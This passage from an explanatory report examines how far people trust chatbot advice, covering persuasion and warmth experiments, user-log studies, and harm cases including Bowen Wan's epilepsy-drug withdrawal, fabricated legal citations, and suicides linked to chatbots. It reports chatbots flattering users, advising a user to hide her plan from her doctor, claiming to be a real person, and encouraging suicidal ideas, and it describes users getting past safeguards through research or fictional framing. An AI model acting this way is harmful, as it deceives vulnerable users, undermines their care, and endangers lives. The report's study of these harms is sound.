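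Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough in their own answer to keep it, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, a cook might reject a chatbot's roasting time and later accept its advice about a drug dose. Even people who consider an adviser unreliable may follow its advice. In Experiment 1, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% adopted its final answer.

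People who had the right answer were somewhat harder to mislead when they were more confident. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an LLM arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of the right one, and 60% of people who were 90% sure. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so this share is probably lower in everyday life, though people also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

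Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people harder to persuade. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly more resistant.

### Why following some of the advice may not help

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the user and the adviser disagree. Let *a* be the probability that the adviser is right and *r* the probability that the user follows it. The user ends up right either by following good advice or by rejecting bad advice. If the user cannot tell which is which, the probability of being right is

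*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

In the final conversations of Experiment 3, *a* was 0, so the formula reduces to 1 − *r*. Everyone in the groups compared here had been right before the conversation. With feedback, 33% of the people whose adviser had been reliable kept their right answer, compared with 79% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 62% and 52%.

In Experiment 1, the adviser was right in about half of the final conversations. When *a* = 0.5, the formula gives 50% for any value of *r*, so persuasion should have left people about as accurate as before. Accuracy fell from 51% to 47% because people accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice (82% against 76%), a difference that could be due to chance.

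For other values of *a*, it helps to rewrite the formula as

(1 − *a*) + *r*(2*a* − 1)

As *r* increases, the result now rises at a constant rate if *a* is above one half and falls at a constant rate if it is below. The best choice is therefore to follow the adviser every time or never. Suppose the adviser is right in 80% of disagreements. A user who always follows it is right 80% of the time, and one who never does is right 20% of the time. A user who follows it 80% of the time, to match its accuracy, is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

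The value of *a* depends on the user as well as the adviser, because it covers only the questions on which they disagree. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of two-option questions and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A user who would be right 60% of the time alone should follow the chatbot when they disagree, because it is right in about 86% of those cases. A specialist who is right 95% of the time should keep their own answer, because the chatbot is right in only about 32% of their disagreements.

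Users can do better than always or never following a chatbot's advice if they accept it often enough when it is right and seldom enough when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements between people and an LLM in which the LLM's earlier record did not affect whether it was right this time. People adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, users do better than always following the LLM only if it is right in less than about 60% of disagreements, and better than never following it only if it is right in more than about 47%. If it were right in 80% of disagreements, they would be right in about 71%, nine points less than if they had always followed it.

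People can end up right more often with a less persuasive adviser. In the final conversations of Experiment 4, the LLM persuaded 78% of people when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, while the human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%. Since each kind of adviser was right about half the time, people ended up right in about 58% of cases with the LLM and 66% with a human. However, the difference in how well people told good advice from bad with each kind of adviser was not statistically significant, and it would matter little with a chatbot that is usually right.

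### Features that make a wrong answer believable

People who cannot judge an answer's content may rely on how it sounds. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues asked evaluators to assess answers from several language models in three rounds. Fluent wording, clear structure and plausible citations often hid errors, and evaluators relied on these features more as the tasks became denser. They also tended to confuse separate qualities, such as correctness and relevance. The study did not vary fluency on its own, so it cannot show how much fluency affects people's judgments.

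In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message stating that a wrong answer was correct, with no reasons. In the final round, 17% of them adopted that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation in which the LLM argued for it. Some false positions are hard to defend, though. When the LLM had to argue for day five in the sourdough question, it gave up that position in 54% of conversations.

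A reader who notices a wrong detail might well make the opposite mistake and reject a correct conclusion. When asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size, the LLM argued for the correct answer but repeatedly made Mount Everest several times too tall.

The LLM's messages in Experiment 4 persuaded more people than the human advisers' messages did. They were about four times as long, which can make an answer look thorough, but they also contained more mathematics and general principles, so length alone may not explain the difference.

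Users seem to be a little more cautious when a chatbot expresses doubt. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after a reply that expressed uncertainty. This caution can help them only if the chatbot expresses doubt more often when it is wrong.

Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most clearly linked to persuasion. If the LLM flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would later adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for the length of the participant's opening message and any disagreement in it. This is still a correlation, because the researchers did not choose at random which participants to flatter. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most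 of them.

Citations help only if people read them. Biswas and Lin cite experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they only weakly supported the answers. In a quiz experiment described below, every chatbot answer, right or wrong, came with working links, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

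People may also pay little attention to explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, often with an explanation, and then chose again. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to choose a particular answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not comply. The researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. It also appeared only where the AI agreed with the participant, who had little reason to read on. Skimming did no obvious harm, as accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the second, almost the 73% that participants would have reached by always following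 the AI.

### Does a warm tone make people more credulous?

Two randomized experiments in 2026 tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth and got different results. The first, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. When asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, for example, it named either the correct answer, a tigress that hunted in Nepal and northern India, or a wrong one, a mosquito. One group saw plain answers, and the other saw the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could consult any website, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

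When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm group. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot's mistakes. But the estimated increase was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree in general, without affecting their ability to spot errors. It had no significant effect on agreement over all six questions, on accuracy, or on whether people checked the answers.

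In the second experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. Some assistants used a warm tone, some explained their points by relating them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, some did both and some did neither.

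The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal references alone each made the drop about seven points smaller on a scale of 0 to 100. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Answers with personal references were about 21 words longer, so longer answers were not automatically more persuasive.

None of this detectably changed what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The decision had no correct answer, so the experiment measured the assistant's influence but not whether people could spot a mistake. It also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, which might have changed people's minds just as often.

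The results of the two experiments also differ on knowledge of AI. In both, people rated their own familiarity with a list of AI terms. In the flood experiment, people who reported more familiarity were more likely to side with the assistant in their final decision, even though they rated its competence lower. In the quiz, people who reported more familiarity were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. One possible reason is that the quiz had facts to look up and the budget decision did not. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that these self-ratings may partly reflect confidence. The knowledge tests that Tully and colleagues used avoid this problem.

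### How often users question answers in real conversations

Participants in experiments know they are being studied. Biswas and Lin instead looked for signs of doubt in saved conversations. In 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges described in section 1, the user responded by checking the answer, with a question such as "What is your source?", or by correcting or objecting to it. In the rest, the user continued without visible doubt.

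In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing, probably because a user soon finds out if computer code doesn't work.

The wording of an answer barely predicted whether the user would question it. Biswas and Lin tried to predict the user's next move from features of the answer such as links, hedges and references to experts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.55. Predictions based on the first request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.59. In the quiz experiment, too, checking depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot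 was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

The logs cannot show how many wrong answers users accepted, because Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were true. A rate of 28.7% might be too low if the chatbot is often wrong, or higher than necessary if it is very accurate. The logs also leave out any checking that users did outside the conversation. In the quiz, almost 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, but many of them looked at other websites. The logs do not record the reactions of users who closed the window without replying.

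The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A language model sorted the messages, and one person reviewed samples of those it labelled as checking or challenging. The reviewer agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many expressions of doubt the model had missed. Even when users do check, it may achieve little, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same chatbot that may have made the mistake.

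### The cost of rejecting good advice

In the quiz experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its wrong answers more often, but also its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. People who trusted chatbots more in general accepted both right and wrong answers more often. This made little difference to their overall accuracy because the researchers had made half of the answers wrong.

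Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general practitioners and other generalists working alone with reference materials. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the number of hard cases as 304 and the doctors' accuracy without reference materials as 22%. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

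A doctor who is right on 36% of the hard cases would be right on about 60% of them by following the system on a randomly chosen half, and on 83% by following it every time. Doctors who reject the system's diagnoses without a good way to spot its mistakes would therefore misdiagnose many patients it had diagnosed correctly.

The comparison probably overstates what hospitals would gain. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and they did not take part. The simulation also did not show what would happen to real patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with a Boston hospital to test the system in practice.

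The results also do not apply directly to someone who types symptoms into a chatbot at home. MAI-DxO could ask for test results, while a home chatbot depends on what the user thinks to mention. The doctors in the comparison worked without the system, so their scores do not show whether doctors would recognise the 17% of its diagnoses that were wrong.

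## What has happened to people who acted on wrong chatbot answers?

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, people have lost money and damaged their careers by acting on wrong answers, and some have fallen seriously ill or died. How well outsiders can reconstruct a case depends largely on whether a record of the conversation exists.

### A replacement for table salt

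A 60-year-old man read about the dangers of too much table salt and decided to cut it from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide, once common in sedatives, builds up in the body and can cause psychosis, a condition called bromism. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he arrived at an emergency room hallucinating and claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

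The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide told his doctors about ChatGPT only after they had brought his psychosis under control. They published the case in August 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, the doctors never saw his conversation but thought he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

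The man may therefore not have received a wrong answer. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so he may have asked a chemistry question, received a reasonable reply and applied it to food. A doctor or pharmacist would probably have asked what he wanted the substitute for.

As the story spread, reports left out much of this uncertainty. The Jerusalem Post reported as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised a newspaper headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic medical article. OpenAI responded that its terms rule out using ChatGPT to treat any health condition, and that it trains its models to encourage people to seek professional guidance.

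### Stopping an epilepsy drug

There is far more evidence about Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who died in February 2026 at age 31. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, and *New York Times* reporters had access to all her ChatGPT conversations. These contained more than 270,000 messages, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026).

Wan had lived with epilepsy since her youth. Around 2021 her medication became less effective, and she began having seizures almost every day. She took disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*. She began talking to ChatGPT in 2023 and told it that she saw it "as a friend". By 2025 they were exchanging about 1,500 messages a week, on subjects including her relationships, health insurance and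 medicines.

She once asked whether they could cut her pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and described this as a common practice called "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had never heard the term.

A different drug eventually reduced her seizures but sometimes made it harder for her to find words. In November 2025 Amazon announced layoffs that included her. She needed a new job within months to have a chance of staying in the United States, and she feared the side effects would ruin her interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose.

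Her parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor, but also drew up a schedule for stopping the drug completely within weeks and encouraged her to continue when she had doubts. Before an appointment on January 29, it told her not to mention the plan. When she declined a blood test that would have revealed it, ChatGPT praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". By February 10 she had stopped taking the drug and was reporting fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures. ChatGPT told her this was only withdrawal. She died about two days later.

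The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a term doctors use when they find no other cause for the death. It kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medication, but uncontrolled seizures raise the risk considerably. Doctors called her reduction of the drug unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Stopping the drug therefore quite likely contributed to her death, though EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested this claim.

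The chatbot's contribution is harder to establish, because the transcripts of what it told her can't show what she would have done without it. She already had a pressing reason to reduce the drug before she asked. But a doctor who knew of her plan could have proposed a safer one, and her parents say the chatbot helped her keep her plan secret.

An OpenAI spokesperson called Wan's story heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. She had mostly used the model GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew one update to that model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, but kept the model available until February 13, 2026, about a day after Wan died.

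### Questions about drugs

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025, according to *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing his parents. They sued OpenAI in May 2026. Nelson had asked ChatGPT about drugs for several years. His parents say he brought it questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*), and that its answers built on his earlier conversations with it.

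At first ChatGPT refused to discuss recreational drugs with him, and PPC Land describes a screenshot of one refusal. His parents allege that this changed after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. They point to OpenAI's written guidance, which instructed its models to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use and to avoid sounding judgmental. OpenAI acknowledged in the same guidance that information alone may influence people.

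There is a reasonable argument for such a policy if the chatbot's information is accurate. Someone who has already decided to take a drug may be safer with that information than with a refusal, and a lecture may drive them to a worse source. Nelson's parents allege that on the night he died, ChatGPT suggested a medicine for his nausea that was dangerous to combine with what he had already taken. They also allege that it didn't warn him of the risk, according to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*.

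Nelson's chat records show that he asked ChatGPT about the drugs that night and that it had encouraged dangerous drug use before. Reports describe three substances, but the disputed advice concerned two, so the cause of death is less simple than the central allegation. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Nelson's mother said that he had trusted ChatGPT and that it had ignored the growing danger he was in.

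### Court cases that never existed

Errors in legal documents are much easier to prove, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would support extending the deadline, and it supplied several that did not exist. The lawyers cited them in a brief in March 2023.

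Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT said that it was, and that the others were in reputable legal databases. Mata's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had generated, without checking those databases. Schwartz later testified that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases.

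In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He objected that the lawyers had failed to check the citations and had stood by them after others questioned them, but he found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Castel also dismissed Mata's lawsuit because it was filed after the deadline, so Mata would probably have lost even without the invented cases.

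Schwartz's ignorance was more understandable in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, than it would be now. Sadeddine and colleagues observe that the public adopted LLMs enthusiastically but often knew little about their flaws. But the problem continued despite wide publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly false citations. By the end of 2025 it had more than 700 entries, and Charlotin was finding two or three new ones a day. At that pace it would have roughly doubled during 2026.

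Many of the entries involve people who represented themselves. They often lack subscriptions to legal databases and may not know how to confirm that a decision exists, whereas lawyers have the means and a professional duty to check. The count has also grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers are more alert to invented cases, so it does not measure how often chatbots invent them. The total could keep rising even if newer models invented cases less often, because more people use AI to write legal documents.

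### A refund the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto. According to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, travellers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow requests after the trip. The chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct rule.

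Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

Nobody has shown that Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated the answer, though news reports often present the case that way. Moffatt used it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. It may have been an older kind of program that displayed a sentence written by an employee, and the mistake would have misled Moffatt just as easily.

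### An invitation from a chatbot

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, aged 76, set out for New York, believing that he was going to meet a woman. He had been exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta, which owns Facebook. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real person, invited him to visit and gave him an address. Wongbandue had begun to have episodes of confusion earlier that year, and his family could not persuade him to stay at home. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in New Jersey, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

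His family gave the messages to the news agency Reuters, so the false statements about the chatbot's identity are well documented. He made the journey because he believed those statements, though they did not directly cause his fall, and a man of his age could have fallen on any journey. A notice above the conversation identified the messages as AI-generated, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

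### Who deferred, and who could have checked?

In each of these cases some way of checking existed, but its cost varied greatly.

| Person | Attitude to the chatbot | Possible check | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with bromism | Unknown | A doctor, pharmacist or reference work | Medical case report, without the conversation |
| Bowen Wan | A friend and medical adviser | Her doctor and a blood test | Full transcripts and an untested lawsuit |
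| Sam Nelson | A trusted adviser, according to his parents | A pharmacist or poison control line | Chat records and an untested lawsuit |
| Steven Schwartz | A source of case law | A legal database | Testimony and a court decision |
| Jake Moffatt | The airline's own information service | The linked page | Screenshot and a tribunal decision |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | A real woman | His family | Messages and his family's account |

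Wan's conversations are the clearest example of someone treating a chatbot as an authority on a serious decision. She already had a goal, though, and the chatbot gave her a plan and reassurance. She might have ignored it if it had firmly opposed her, so we can't tell from her case whether it influenced her more because she deferred to it or because it agreed with her. The same is true of Nelson's case.

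Schwartz deferred to ChatGPT in a narrower sense, relying on it both to find court decisions and to confirm that they existed, although a search of a legal database would have taken minutes.

Moffatt also failed to check the answer, but it is hard to call this careless. Moffatt trusted the airline more than the technology, and customers normally expect a company to know its own refund policy. Few people would open a second page to confirm what they had read on the first.

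Wongbandue doesn't fit on the scale from authority to text generator, because he seems not to have accepted that he was talking to a program. Advice to verify a chatbot's answers would mean little to someone who believed a woman had written them. His family questioned the story, but he left anyway.

Wan and Nelson could easily have checked the answers they got, but doing so might have had consequences they wanted to avoid. Wan's doctor might have objected to her plan, and Nelson would have had to admit his drug use to someone. A reminder that chatbots make mistakes could have helped Schwartz, who did not know that ChatGPT invented cases. It would probably have been less help to someone who had reasons not to ask anyone else, especially when the chatbot advised secrecy.

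### Which cases become public

These six cases cannot show how often people come to harm. The single patient with bromism received so much attention partly because the condition is rare and sounds strange. Live Science covered the case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* when the medical report appeared, and again later in *Diagnostic dilemma*. Readers who see the story several times may easily think it involves several patients.

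Deaths also attract lawsuits, and a complaint gives one side's account. Lawyers who select a few dozen messages from 270,000 can quote each one accurately and still give a misleading picture of the whole. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which sues technology companies, represents both Wan's parents and Nelson's. Their claims may still be true, but neither case against OpenAI has gone to trial yet.

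Some people would die after asking chatbots about medicine even if chatbots had no effect. About 50 million people have epilepsy, or roughly 0.6% of the world's population. If the same share applies to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, about 7 million of them have it. At an annual rate of one sudden death per 1,000 people with epilepsy, about 7,000 of these users would die that way each year, and some of them would have asked ChatGPT about their medication. A death after such a conversation is therefore weak evidence on its own that the chatbot contributed. The evidence in Wan's case is much stronger, because the records describe a specific plan, her decision to follow it and her worsening symptoms.

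Published cases also lag behind the technology. Wan's parents sued more than eight months after her death, and Nelson's parents sued almost a year after his. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved. Current models may make these mistakes less often, but they may also make new ones that have not yet appeared in court filings or medical journals.

Less dramatic harms are easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a lump is harmless, and she waits three months before seeing a doctor. She may never learn whether the delay mattered, and the doctor may not ask why she waited. If the man with bromism had not mentioned ChatGPT, his doctors might never have known he had used it. Small financial losses also rarely become public, since few people would pursue an airline for more than a year over C$650.

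False citations in court filings come to light because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for them. Readers of a business plan or a school essay rarely have as strong a reason to look for invented figures. A company that finds an invented figure in its own work can correct it without telling anyone, and may never trace a bad decision back to it.

Harm from trusting a chatbot too little is probably the least visible kind. If someone with chest pain ignores a chatbot's correct advice to call an ambulance and dies, the family has no reason to sue the chatbot's maker. People who follow such advice and recover seldom appear in case reports either. Lawsuits and medical reports therefore contain almost no information about how many people chatbots have helped, or how many would have been better off taking a chatbot's advice.

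## What is known about the suicides linked to chatbots?

Most of the public evidence on suicides linked to chatbots comes from families' lawsuits. The company that made the chatbot replies weeks or months later, sometimes with other messages from the dead person's account. Police, coroners and journalists may add evidence.

Anyone in the US who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988. The International Association for Suicide Prevention and Befrienders Worldwide list crisis centres in other countries.

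### Who has read the conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents quoted some of them when they sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI objected that they had used only selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts, The Decoder reports. But it filed them under seal, so *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* was written without access to them. The family's lawyers gave the data from Raine's account to the *Washington Post* for analysis, according to *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025). Most people have seen only what one side or the other chose to quote.

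Other cases rest on different kinds of evidence. Nearly everything known about the conversations of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old American who died in late 2025, comes from his mother's 59-page complaint. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) added an interview with his former partner. A widow in Belgium gave her husband's messages to the press. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, had posted many of his conversations online. In England, police investigated 16-year-old Luca Walker's use of ChatGPT and told an inquest what they had found.

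### What "AI-induced suicide" assumes

The phrase "AI-induced suicide" implies that AI caused the death. By early December 2026, no court or inquest was known to have established this in any of the cases described here.

Walker's inquest, held in March 2026, came closest to an independent examination. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he had asked ChatGPT for information about suicide hours before his death in May 2025. A police officer testified that the chatbot is designed to suggest organisations such as Samaritans, but that Walker had got around this and received an answer by saying he was asking for research. The inquest also heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had been a formative factor in his mental health struggles, which his parents had known nothing about.

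The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, was troubled that ChatGPT had not stopped the conversation, but felt unable to act because AI was spreading so widely. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports that the court recorded the death as suicide. Inquests in England establish who died and when, where and how, but do not decide who is legally to blame.

OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an AI-generated entry on Walker's case in a database of AI incidents, states that the chatbot's failure to block the information "directly contributed to his death". The police evidence supports only the narrower claim that Walker asked for the information and received it a few hours before he died.

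American courts have not settled the question either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit proceed, but that ruling meant only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. The case was settled in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence. The suits against OpenAI have not yet gone to trial.

### How many cases are known

By early December 2026, families, police or journalists had publicly linked at least 18 suicides to conversations with chatbots. Six of the people who died were minors, the youngest aged 13. Fourteen of the 18 had used ChatGPT, two Character.AI, one Chai and one Gemini. These counts do not show that ChatGPT is more dangerous, because it has far more users than Character.AI or Chai.

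The 18 include Soelberg. They also include three people, one of them Walker, who are reported only to have asked for information. They do not include a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia whom police shot dead in April 2025. He had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he knew through ChatGPT.

Twelve of the deaths occurred in 2025 and three in 2026. Such cases often become public only after a long delay, as Wan's and Nelson's did, so more deaths from 2026 will probably come to light, and the lower count doesn't show that chatbots have become safer. Many other cases may never become known because nobody looks at the person's chatbot account.

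The number of lawsuits has grown faster than the number of known deaths. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre counted at least 10 suits filed by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. Seven of the people involved had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

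In early 2026 a California court brought the suits against OpenAI together under one judge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 suits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12. By December 1, 2026, there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) from Focal News, a small local news site.

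Not all of these 33 suits concern a suicide. Some of the plaintiffs are alive, including two who, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), are recovering from psychosis that ChatGPT induced. The 33 also exclude suits against other companies and suits that several US states brought against OpenAI (International Business Times, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026).

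### A Belgian man and an American boy

The first widely reported case was a Belgian man in his thirties, who died in March 2023 after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and discussed it with the chatbot. According to reports based on messages his widow shared, he came to think that he could sacrifice his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Eliza encouraged this idea, asked why he had not acted sooner, and told him they would live together in paradise.

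Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was working to make its model safer. Much more is public about the messages than about the man's health and circumstances. His anxiety seems to have come before his attachment to the chatbot, which would mean that Eliza reinforced an existing crisis.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, in April 2023. He grew deeply attached to a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. She also alleges that just before he died, the chatbot urged him to come home to it, and she believes he would still be alive without its encouragement.

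In a romantic role-play, the last message's request to come home could be an ordinary line of dialogue, and a program continuing the story might produce it without any sign that the boy meant something else. But according to the lawsuit, Setzer had expressed suicidal thoughts in those final conversations. If so, the chatbot's design was more at fault than its words, because it let the story continue after he had mentioned suicide.

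In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, which had invested heavily in the company, ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports. Another family linked Character.AI to the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado in November 2023. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot based on a video game character.

### Adam Raine and the hundred referrals

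Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. Towards the end of his life he became withdrawn. He had lost his place on the school basketball team and, because of an illness, had moved to online classes.

His parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific information about suicide, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). In one exchange they cite, he wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plan and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it out of sight. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

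OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called Raine's death devastating but said a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it. The company also said he had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and had got around ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character.

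The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and validate a suicide plan in the next, and the parents themselves acknowledge that ChatGPT repeatedly advised their son to seek help. If OpenAI's 100 referrals fell within the roughly five months when he discussed suicide with it, he received nearly five a week. ChatGPT therefore often gave the recommended response, but this also means that the software detected signs of danger week after week while the conversations continued.

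The number alone is not enough to judge how much the referrals helped. A reader would also need to know how many messages about suicide received no referral, and what ChatGPT wrote next when Raine dismissed a referral. Those details are in the sealed transcripts.

OpenAI's evidence that Raine was at risk before he used ChatGPT apparently consists largely of his own statements to it. There is no obvious reason to doubt them, and many people who die by suicide have had suicidal thoughts for years. But later events can still harm someone already at risk, so an earlier history makes the chatbot's contribution harder to measure without ruling it out.

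### Two men with delusions

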